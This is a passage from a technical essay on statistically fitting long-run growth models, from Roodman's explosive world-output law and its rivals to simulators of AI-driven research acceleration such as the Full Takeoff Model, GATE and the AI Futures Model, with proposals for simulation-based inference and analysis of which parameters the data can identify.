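| 2000–2010 | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.4% | 3.6% |

Growth was three percentage points above the prediction in the 1950s and almost three points below it in the 2010s. Output rose 14-fold between 1950 and 2019, which should have more than quadrupled the growth rate, but the growth rate fell.

None of the recent misses is statistically extreme, because the fitted shocks are very large. At the 2019 level of output, they have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, whereas actual annual growth since 1950 has varied by about 1.4 points. Such large shocks help the model accommodate both the nineteenth century and the present.

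Fitting the model only to the data before each date is a harder test. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of the work, shows that the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, while the four since 1990 are low relative to the forecasts. Nicholas Joseph, in a review quoted under Gertler's forum post of the same title (2020), accepts that a good model can miss in one period but argues that it shouldn't keep missing in the same direction.

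Roodman also points out that most of recorded output lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because the parameters were fitted to the same record and the simulated histories vary so much that the band between those percentiles is very wide. One simulated economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and others haven't done so by 5000 CE.

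### What 2047 implies about growth in 2019

Anyone can check the forecast with the formula for the remaining time, 1/(B × g). If B is 0.55 and growth is 3%, explosion is

1 / (0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years

away, which from 2019 means 2080. For it to come in 2047, growth in 2019 would have to have been about 6.5%. Roodman's full equation gives an expected 7.1%, slightly more because random shocks lower the typical path. The actual figure was 2.9%. Even the latest of the four dates, 2073, requires 4.3%.

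The discrepancy arises because the model calculates growth from the level of output alone, without using recent growth rates. On the median path, output in 2026 would be about 67% above its 2019 level, while growth of 3% a year would give 23%. For rich economies growing at 2%, the same formula puts the explosion in 2110, 91 years after 2019.

Resetting the growth rate like this is not a proper refit. Roodman also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, so a few slow decades may be a poor guide to the trend. That pattern makes renewed acceleration worth taking seriously, but it is a poor reason to prefer 2047 to 2080, because forecasting when the slowdown will end would require evidence about its cause.

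Johansen and Sornette interpret the date as a sign that the system will change its behaviour, not as a forecast of infinite output. Roodman likewise interprets it as evidence of instability in either direction, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

### Kremer, Jones and the missing population feedback

Kremer argues that growth accelerated because more people produce more ideas, and better technology then feeds more people. He estimated B for population at between 1.0 and 1.2. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56 for population and a median explosion year of 2175. Kremer and Roodman cover different periods, so the estimation method may not explain the whole difference between their estimates.

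The second half of Kremer's loop no longer works as it did because richer people now have fewer children, and Kremer adjusted the model to allow for this. J. C. Mourrat, another commenter on Gertler's post, argues that a model of early growth naturally stops working at some point, and that the randomness in Roodman's model is a technical improvement with no new insight into whether an explosion is coming. This seems right about the forecast, but the random version made it possible to measure how badly the law fits the nineteenth century and the years since 1990.

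Charles Jones's 2001 model of very long-run growth shows why the break in the loop matters. In a simplified version of its equation for technology A and population P,

dA/dt = k × √A × P.

The square root means that each advance makes the next proportional advance harder, so long-run growth depends on how population changes. If people live at subsistence and population rises in proportion to technology, the equation becomes dA/dt ∝ A^1.5, which is the explosive law with B = 0.5. If population instead grows at 1% regardless of income, the growth rate of technology settles at 2%. If population stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero.

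Roodman replies that population growth doesn't explain steady growth very well either. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Supporters of Jones's view could answer that ideas cross borders and that the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time. If so, the recent steady growth is also temporary, but it would end in a slowdown.

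### A few exponential steps instead of a curve

Hanson instead modeled output as a series of periods with constant growth rates, each faster than the last. A sum of four exponentials fits two million years of output with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best explosive curve. The terms double every 230,000 years (hunting), 860 years (farming), 58 years, and 15 years (industry). Hanson found no natural interpretation for the 58-year term, so he preferred a version that has only three growth modes and allows gradual transitions.

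The sum has a smaller error partly because it has eight free parameters and the curve has three. Both of Hanson's versions also overestimate recent growth. A 15-year doubling time means growth of 4.7% a year, but output has grown by about 3.5% a year since 1990. In the preferred version, the industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years and overtakes the farming mode in 2020, which implies growth of around 5.5% at that point. Hanson also forecasts a new mode in which the economy doubles every week or two, based on three earlier jumps in growth, one of which was from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting.

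Roodman's likelihood-ratio test firmly rejects a single constant growth rate for the past 12,000 years, but hardly anyone believes in one. The test doesn't settle the matter because it leaves out the serious alternative, which is a few different rates.

### Doubts about the ancient data

Benjamin Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questions whether growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy, partly because the evidence for early periods is poor. In a comment on the post, Roodman replied that proportionality (B = 1) isn't the important question, because any B above zero leads to an explosion. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable.

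Roodman tested how much errors in the output figures matter. Dividing every figure by e^h, where h is its error range, lowers B to 0.49 and moves the predicted explosion to 2050. Multiplying by e^h gives a B of 0.62 and an explosion in 2043. With an older output series by the economist Brad DeLong and data only up to 2000, B falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and the predicted explosion moves from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

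The estimates are therefore robust to errors that shift all the ancient figures in the same direction, but errors that vary between dates are a separate problem. Moving a few million people from the 3000 BCE population estimate to the 4000 BCE estimate would preserve the long-run growth but change whether it looks smooth or stepped, which is what Hanson and Roodman disagree about.

### Three histories in one series

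The record is compatible with at least three accounts. Growth may accelerate smoothly, with large and persistent shocks. It may have jumped twice, with farming and with industry, and been roughly steady in between. Or it may have accelerated for as long as population responded to output, then slowed permanently after about 1960. This is equifinality across model structures, and the three accounts give very different forecasts for 2100. Under the first, output explodes by then. Under the second, it reaches 11 times its 2019 level if growth is 3% a year. Under the third, it reaches about three times that level if growth averages 1.5%.

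The transformed variable X shows why the argument is hard to settle. If growth accelerated smoothly, X should fall by about the same amount every year. It fell at only a quarter of the fitted rate between 1 and 1000 CE and at twice the fitted rate between 1820 and 1913, which suggests that growth accelerated in steps. But from 1970 to 2019 it fell at nearly 90% of the fitted rate, so a supporter of smooth acceleration can regard the recent slowdown as a return to trend after an unusually fast 150 years.

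Data from a second planet would help, and the closest substitute is data from separate regions before they were in regular contact. Roodman considered this, but Eurasia dominates the world total, and the figures for the Americas before 1500 are too few and too uncertain. The cause of the acceleration is also an open question. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives the same kind of curve from new combinations of existing things, and the step-by-step version of its model never reaches infinity.

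### Modelling population, technology and income separately

The three accounts differ most in what happens to population and income, so the obvious next step is to split output into those parts. Roodman's one-variable equation can't do this. Fitting it to income per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then surged, gives B = 1.7, and the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

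Roodman therefore also describes a model economy in which technology, capital, population and human capital all grow through reinvested output. The model has about 15 parameters, no randomness and no general formula for its path. In one simulation, the economy explodes around 1800 if the three scarcer inputs each start at 0.03117, but never takes off if they start at 0.03107. When Roodman added a natural resource that production depletes, output collapsed to zero instead of exploding.

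Roodman left adding random shocks to this model for later. With shocks, the likelihood would be intractable, because nobody has measured the level of technology. A particle filter could estimate the likelihood if the modeller can specify the measurement errors, but its simulated copies of the economy would have to stay close to the data across gaps of up to 5,000 years, in a system where tiny differences determine whether the economy takes off. Simulation-based inference needs only complete runs of the model. Each run would start in 10,000 BCE, produce population and income at the recorded dates, add errors of realistic size, and interpolate income before 1500 by Roodman's rule. Runs in which output explodes before 2019 must count as failures to match, because actual output did not explode.

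These summary statistics might help to distinguish the three accounts:

- **Population growth and income growth, separately, for several periods.** In a subsistence economy nearly all growth goes into population. Jones's account requires the balance to shift as fertility falls.
- **The relation between income and later population growth, before and after about 1900.** A change of sign would be evidence that the feedback behind the acceleration has broken.
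- **The slope of growth against the logarithm of output within each era.** Smooth acceleration implies a rising slope throughout, while steps imply flat stretches separated by jumps.
- **Growth of income per person in the richest countries since 1820.** World totals mix this with catch-up growth in poorer countries, which can't continue indefinitely.
- **The correlation between successive forecast errors.** Long runs of errors in one direction suggest a change of regime rather than independent shocks.

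The summaries should exclude income before 1500, except at the few dates with separate estimates, because a fit to interpolated figures would mostly recover the interpolation rule. The error-rate test described under ABC model choice would measure how often ABC picks the right account using these summaries. The most informative summaries depend on a single fall in fertility and about 70 years of good data, so the test may well show that ABC still can't tell the accounts apart.

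## Setting up a fit for a simulator of AI-driven growth

If AI can take over research, it could cause the next acceleration in world output, and several groups have built simulators of how that might happen. Unlike the data on ancient output, the data for fitting these simulators are frequent and detailed, but most of the series are less than ten years old, and AI has noticeably sped up its own development only since about 2025.

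### The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model estimates when AI could do all the work in the economy. Spending on chips, training and research determines effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. The main outputs are the dates at which AI can do 20% and 100% of tasks, and the paths of hardware, software and economic output.

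The model has several dozen parameters, which Davidson set by judgement. For example, he assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes a million times more effective compute. He based that figure on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. With his original values, the model reaches full automation around 2040.

*GATE* (2025) describes a simulator of the whole economy from the research organisation Epoch AI. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested. The simulator's outputs include consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated. GATE computes investment instead of taking it from a data series. It assumes a planner who knows the future and chooses saving and investment to maximise the discounted value of consumption, so every run has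 to solve an optimisation problem. According to Epoch AI, GATE has many parameters. Users can change their default values, and the results are forecasts conditional on the values used.

The AI Futures Model covers only AI research at a leading company. Its inputs are yearly series for human labour and compute, and it divides the compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. AI takes over coding tasks and gradually acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Both speed up research, which improves software and so raises effective compute. The outputs are dates for milestones such as the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete.

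METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. The model's developers say that some of the values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses. Each developer supplies a separate set of probability distributions. In the August 2026 version, the preferred way to estimate when AI will automate all coding is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Estimates of this speed-up from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong AI model lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months, and developer Daniel Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

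The authors also revise their forecasts by hand. Three months after the model came out, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Such revisions may well be sensible, but an outsider can't tell how much weight the authors gave each piece of evidence.

### The Jones law

All three simulators use some version of a law from Charles Jones's work on economic growth:

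(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

Here A is the quality of the software, I is the research input, and θ is a single constant rather than the whole set of parameters. A positive β means improvements become harder to find as software gets better. If λ is below 1, doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones's simplified equation for world technology in the previous section is the special case where β = 0.5, λ = 1 and the research input is population.

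If software quality, A, doubles, research input has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep A growing at the same rate. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, that means four times the input. While humans do the research, the extra input has to come from hiring and larger budgets. If AI does the research, input can rise with A. If input doubles whenever A does, growth accelerates when λ/β is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines both effects in one parameter, r, with the same threshold.

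Modellers disagree about what counts as research input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses only the compute for experiments, on the assumption that compute limits progress more than labour does. METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters, replaces I^λ with

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating half of them doubles the labour on each of the others. The share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Model also multiplies research input by research taste.

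### How modellers have used data so far

A 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model rested largely on one data point, the assumption that the AI systems of late 2024, with an effective compute of about 10²⁷ operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The update kept Davidson's gap in compute between 1% and 100% automation, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² operations. This change alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2032, and faster growth in compute and software efficiency moved it to late 2028. The update also gives three scenarios with different assumptions about growth and automation. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, 2027 or 2028 in the central one and 2035 in the conservative one. The mean estimate is 2030.

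The update solved for one unknown using one number, so the model was certain to match that number, which was a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%. The calculation also held the millionfold distance fixed, although a larger distance combined with a higher requirement would have fitted the same observation.

The appendix to *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, a preprint about a different growth model, looks more like a formal fit. It uses the simulated method of moments to estimate four AI parameters from six targets for 2024 and 2025. However, two of the targets are normalisations and two are forecasts. One forecast is the date, about 46 years ahead, when AI research passes a threshold. The appendix says this date is not a target, but also says it identifies one of the parameters. The other two targets are an AI share of research effort of 41%, which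 was not measured, and an initial productivity growth rate of 4.6%, which the appendix says nobody has directly observed.

The standard errors come from adding 10% noise to these targets, so they mostly reflect that choice. The appendix tests the model by running it from 2020 and comparing the results with rough historical benchmarks. The average deviation is only 6.7%, but the model's productivity growth for 2024 in this test is 1.0%, which is hard to reconcile with an initial rate of 4.6%.

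The closest approach to simulation-based inference came in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in a baseline period, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They kept the AI Futures Model and its parameter distributions but retained only the simulated paths that matched the new estimate, which is in effect rejection ABC with one summary statistic.

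In the retained paths, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 makes the forecast slower, because it rules out many paths on which the speed-up was growing quickly.

This does use data, but the result depends heavily on the tail of the prior. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive author's distribution had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 paths would have reached it, and what those paths do next depends on guesses about extreme parameter values. Such a low probability may also mean that the simulator is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations, including faulty parameters and missing mechanisms, but reached no strong conclusion.

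The 1.7 is also uncertain. A Chinese news report on METR's study, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), gives the overall acceleration as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI causes 80% of the excess over 1, its own contribution is 1.4 to 2.4 times, before allowing for error in the 80%. An ABC fit should accept paths across that range.

A full simulation-based fit would estimate the important parameters jointly from several series and test the method on artificial records. None of these exercises does both. The design below is a proposal for a full fit, and its numbers should be revised after a pilot run.

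### The data in 2026

The lengths in this table are approximate. The suggested errors for compute, spending, staff, revenue and loss are judgements.

| Series | Years of data | Recent growth | Error to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 14 | 4 to 5 times a year | Factor of 1.5, more for undisclosed runs |
| Experiment compute | A few, with gaps | Mostly confidential | Factor of 2 or 3 |
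| Spending | A few, with gaps | 2.5 times a year | 20% |
| Research staff | A few, with gaps | Perhaps 2 times a year | 30% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 14, from few models | 3 to 5 times a year | The whole range of growth rates |
| Capability indices | 3 to 4 | 15 points a year, then 29 | Depends on assumed difficulty of tests |
| Time horizons | 7 | Doubling every 135 days in 2025 | Factor of 2.3 in the level, 10% in the doubling time |
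| Revenue | 4 | 10 times per 15 index points | 20% |
| Pretraining loss | A few | Differs between companies | Small for one company on one text, otherwise large |

Capability indices combine many tests into a single score. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

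Data points in the same series often share errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move all the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The observation model should therefore draw one common shift for each simulated series, plus a separate error for each AI model. If a simulator assumes that coding becomes fully automated at a certain horizon, a shift by a factor of 2.3 would move the date of full automation by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 2025 pace.

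The index figures in the table are for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. Their ratio is 1.9, but 凤凰网's article reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. A ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

Some of the series also depend on each other. According to the preprint's appendix, Epoch AI's database infers undisclosed training compute partly from a model's performance. Fitting performance to those figures would therefore partly recover the rule used to infer them. Similarly, the AI Futures Model converts effective compute into index points in a way that reproduces the current level and growth rate of Epoch AI's index, so those two numbers can't count as evidence for the model. Earlier changes in the growth rate can.

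Experiment compute is hard to measure, but leaving it out could be the worst mistake. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers experiment compute a likely cause of the recent acceleration. In METR's simpler model, the central value of the exponent ζ is about 0.7. If experiment compute rose to three times its previous trend, software would improve 3^0.7 ≈ 2.2 times as fast without any automation. A fit that ignored this would attribute the entire change to automation.

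### Parameters and priors

A first fit should use METR's simpler model, because its priors are public and it runs almost instantly. For the AI Futures Model, these eight parameters are a reasonable set to estimate:

- the growth rate of software efficiency in a reference year, which replaces θ because it is easier to choose a prior for it;
- β;
- the exponents on labour and on experiment compute;
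- how easily labour and compute can replace each other;
- the effective compute at which AI can do half of coding tasks, and how quickly the share rises around that point;
- the rate at which research taste improves.

The other parameters should keep their priors and vary from run to run. Some of them, such as the ultimate limit on software efficiency, matter only after AI has automated research, so historical data can't inform them. Fixing them at their medians would make the forecast too narrow.

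The standard versions of these simulators are deterministic, but real progress depends on chance discoveries and on when companies release their models. A first step toward modeling this randomness would be to add a yearly random shock to software growth, with a standard deviation of perhaps 20% of the growth rate. That standard deviation should be a ninth parameter.

Before fitting, the modeller should run a prior predictive check. METR's simpler model shows how much this can reveal. The middle of its prior for the share of research tasks that AI could automate in January 2026 is 37.5%. Software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute would be about 8.5 times larger by November, which raises the share to 56%. Human labour then becomes 2.3 times as productive. But labour's exponent α is only about 0.21, so research speeds up by a factor of only about 1.2.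 Even with the most favourable value of every parameter, research speeds up only about 1.8-fold.

A speed-up of 1.7 is therefore at the edge of what these priors allow. Either the estimate is too high, the priors are too narrow, or the model lacks something important. Research taste is an obvious candidate for the missing part, since METR deliberately left it out. The modeller needs to investigate the mismatch before fitting, because the fit would otherwise push several parameters to the ends of their ranges and return a deceptively narrow posterior.

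### Summaries and simulation budget

The summaries should mostly measure growth rates in different periods, since those are more reliable than levels and show any acceleration:

- growth in algorithmic efficiency up to 2022 and since;
- the doubling time of time horizons in 2019–2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026;
- growth in the capability index before and after October 2025;
- the speed-up of programmers at two dates in 2026, with very large errors.

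Those errors have to be large because recent estimates of the speed-up range from 1.04 times in a METR study to 4 times in the survey of Anthropic's staff. The METR study probably underestimates the speed-up, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff survey may well overestimate it.

Revenue and pretraining loss are better kept for checking the fit. Each would need extra parameters to connect it to effective compute, and revenue also depends on prices and how much compute a company reserves for customers.

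Ten summaries are too many for plain ABC, but neural posterior estimation (NPE) can use them all. Sequential ABC with three or four of the summaries would provide an independent check. The run times below are assumptions, and the totals are for 16 processors.

| Simulator | Method | Time per run | Runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's simpler model | NPE and sequential ABC | 0.01 seconds | 100,000 | 1 minute |
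| AI Futures Model | NPE, with ABC as a check | 1 second | 50,000 | 52 minutes |
| Full Takeoff Model | NPE, with ABC as a check | 5 seconds | 50,000 | 4.3 hours |
| GATE | Emulator and history matching | 5 minutes | 1,320 | 7 hours |

Another 500 runs of each of the first three simulators would provide artificial records for the rank and coverage tests. The total computing time is manageable, so it isn't a reason to set the parameters by hand.

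### GATE and failed optimisations

GATE is different because its optimisation can fail. Epoch AI warns that the model's predictions become unreliable for certain parameter ranges, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change substantially. A poor solution is harder to notice than a crash because it may look like an ordinary forecast, and a neural network would learn from it as if it were one.

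With ten free parameters, the usual rule for emulators gives 100 design points and ten validation points per wave. The modeller should run each point three times: twice at the same settings with different starting guesses for the optimiser, and once at slightly different settings. If the two runs at the same settings differ, the one with lower discounted consumption is certainly wrong, because the planner should maximise it. If the third run gives a very different result, the modeller should examine the point more closely. Four waves of 110 points with three runs each make the 1,320 runs in the table.

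The modeller can then train a classifier to predict where the optimiser tends to fail, and direct repairs and extra runs to that region. The region should stay in the prior, because these failures are numerical. Until the modeller repairs them, the emulator can predict the output there from nearby successful runs, with a larger standard deviation.

GATE also needs an allowance for model error. It leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it shouldn't have to match total economic growth unless the modeller adds the missing growth separately. A planner who had known in 2015 what AI would be able to do would probably have invested far more than real companies did. To match the actual spending, a fit might exaggerate the cost of expanding quickly, which would make the forecast too slow. GATE has an optional module for investors' uncertainty that could reduce this error.

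### Fitting through 2024 and forecasting 2025 and 2026

The backtest uses the same stored runs. The modeller hides everything after December 2024, trains a network on the shortened records, and scores the network's forecasts for the next two years. METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, so using them involves some hindsight, but the fit can at least exclude AI models released after 2024.

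Each forecast needs two scores. One uses the actual compute and staff of 2025 and 2026, which tests the simulator's equations. The other uses inputs that someone could have projected in 2024. These inputs can differ greatly. The Full Takeoff Model originally had effective compute growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the 2025 update raised this to 12, which makes a 23-fold difference over two years.

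The benchmark should assume constant growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) puts the doubling time of time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the historical rate and 6.5-fold at the 2025 rate, so a benchmark using the historical rate would have been too low by about a factor of two after one year. The score should be based on the growth of horizons because their level is uncertain by a factor of 2.3.

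METR thinks a backtest of its simpler model on data from before 2026 is probably infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. This objection is serious because, with f close to zero, the automation parameters have almost no effect on the record up to 2024, so the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 would use those parameters' priors nearly unchanged. The backtest would still test those priors, the Jones law and the fitting method. A second split, fitting through 2025 and forecasting 2026, would include a little automation in the fitted data but leave only one year to score.

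The modeller should also choose the scoring rule before looking at the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories of prediction, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario.

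## Which parameters of AI growth the record can pin down

Over most of the years with data, AI software has improved at a fairly steady pace while research inputs also grew steadily. Simulators can easily match this record, but steady growth contains little information about how fast progress would accelerate if AI took over the research.

### A ridge of equally good fits

The Jones law makes the growth rate of software quality A proportional to A^(−β) × I^λ, where I is research input. Suppose research input has grown by 0.5 a year in natural logarithms (a factor of 1.65) and software by 0.6 (a factor of 1.82). Software growth can stay constant only if the rise in I^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which requires

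λ × 0.5 = β × 0.6.

So λ/β must be 1.2, but λ and β themselves could be 0.6 and 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0, or 2.4 and 2.0. Each pair reproduces the same history exactly, given a suitable constant θ. A longer or more accurate record of the same steady growth would not distinguish between these pairs.

Now suppose AI supplies all the research input, so that I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which is the explosive law from the world-output case with B = λ − β. Starting from the same growth of 0.6, software quality becomes infinite after

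1 / ((λ − β) × 0.6)

years, or 16.7, 8.3 and 4.2 years for the three pairs. Real software can't become infinitely good, but the dates of finite milestones differ just as much, because growth reaches ten times its initial rate after 90% of that time. Steady growth therefore reveals whether progress would accelerate, which depends on λ/β, but not when, which depends on λ − β.

Data can distinguish the pairs only when growth departs from its steady rate. If software growth is g instead of 0.6, it changes at a proportional rate of β × (0.6 − g), so a small gap between g and 0.6 shrinks at a rate of β × 0.6 a year. Half of the gap closes in 2.3 years if β = 0.5 and in seven months if β = 2. The third and fourth columns of the table show software growth after input growth suddenly doubles to 1.0, which eventually raises software growth to 1.2. The last two columns apply to full automation.

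| λ | β | Growth after one year | Growth after five years | Tenfold faster growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.14 | 15 years | 16.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 7.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 3.8 years | 4.2 years |

To distinguish the first two pairs, a modeller would have to measure software growth in the first year with an error well below 0.15. Current measurements are far less precise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency ranging from threefold to tenfold, or 1.1 to 2.3 in natural logarithms. After five years the three growth rates are almost the same again, so measuring growth then would be too late.

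### Estimates from productivity, chess and AI research

The same problem affects much longer records. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fitted the Jones law to US productivity and the number of US researchers from 1948 to 2014. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for separating the exponents by 1 − ρ², so the 67 annual observations count as about three. The estimated exponents were λ = 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and β = 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

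A likelihood-ratio test failed to reject λ = 0 (p = 0.13), so the data did not establish that the number of researchers matters. There may be good independent reasons to think that research raises productivity, but a modeller who relies on them should include them explicitly in the prior.

Computer chess gives a clearer result. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the chess program Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and used the number of test runs per day as the research input. This input was much less closely correlated with efficiency, so they could estimate both exponents, obtaining λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Here the data rejected λ = 0 (p = 0.004). Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of testing would have given a ratio of 2.4 instead of 0.83, because that shortcut is reliable only when growth is steady. However, developers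 may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the extra tests would be an effect of progress, but the fit would treat them as a cause.

For computer vision, the only output figure was an average growth rate for 2012 to 2022. A Bayesian fit with very wide priors gave a 90% interval for λ/β from 0.82 to 2.42, a factor of 3. The separate intervals for β and λ were much wider, spanning factors of 18 and 21. The result also depended on the prior for the initial rate of progress, because when progress was slower than this prior implied, the fit tended to attribute the difference to diminishing returns.

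The table adds two newer estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published the one for language models in 2025. The one for leading AI companies, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), compares growth in the efficiency of running AI models with growth in research staff.

| Field | Research input | λ/β | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming λ > 0 |
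| Computer chess | Test runs | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Language models | Published research | 1.89 | 90% interval 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Leading AI companies | Staff | 1.07 | 95% interval 0.45 to 2.52 |

These intervals do not account for errors in the choice of input. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from computer vision, so counting only language research misses some of the work behind them. If the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true ratio is higher than the estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias in the other direction. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements, such as the transformer architecture, help mainly at large scale,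 so the same research might have achieved less with fixed compute.

The choice of output measure matters as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year. λ/β is then 1 if measured efficiency also triples each year, and 2.1 if it improves tenfold. The record therefore determines even this ratio only loosely.

### From a ratio to a date

Chan and colleagues use such estimates to forecast software progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's exponents across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. They forecast that, if no other bottleneck emerged, each doubling after full automation would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

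Halving both exponents would leave the ratio unchanged and fit a steady history equally well, but the same calculation would then give about 32 months, while doubling both would give about 10 months. The averaging does not narrow this range, because the exponents in each field are so poorly determined.

Tadepalli asks only whether progress would accelerate, which the data can address better. In this model, acceleration requires AI to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to take over new tasks fast enough. Each process has its own ratio of returns, and both ratios must exceed 1. The technology level has no natural units, so the data identify these ratios but not the underlying exponents. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks.

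When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The analysis is more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

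### Can labour replace compute?

All these ratios treat research input as a single quantity, but AI research needs both labour and compute for experiments. Automation could multiply labour quickly while compute grew slowly. The effect on research input would then depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the available compute caps research input.

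Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. With total research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, meaning labour and compute are good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. Since σ cannot be negative, the natural reading is that it is near zero, with almost no substitution.

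Under the first result, an explosion could happen if λ/β is above 1. Under the second, it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and human researchers alone could then produce one.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company can run constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, so the estimated σ depends only on how staff numbers changed with relative prices. The 2024 ratio is itself in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

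There is also an intermediate case, σ = 1. If compute accounts for a share γ of research input, an explosion then requires

(1 − γ) × λ/β > 1.

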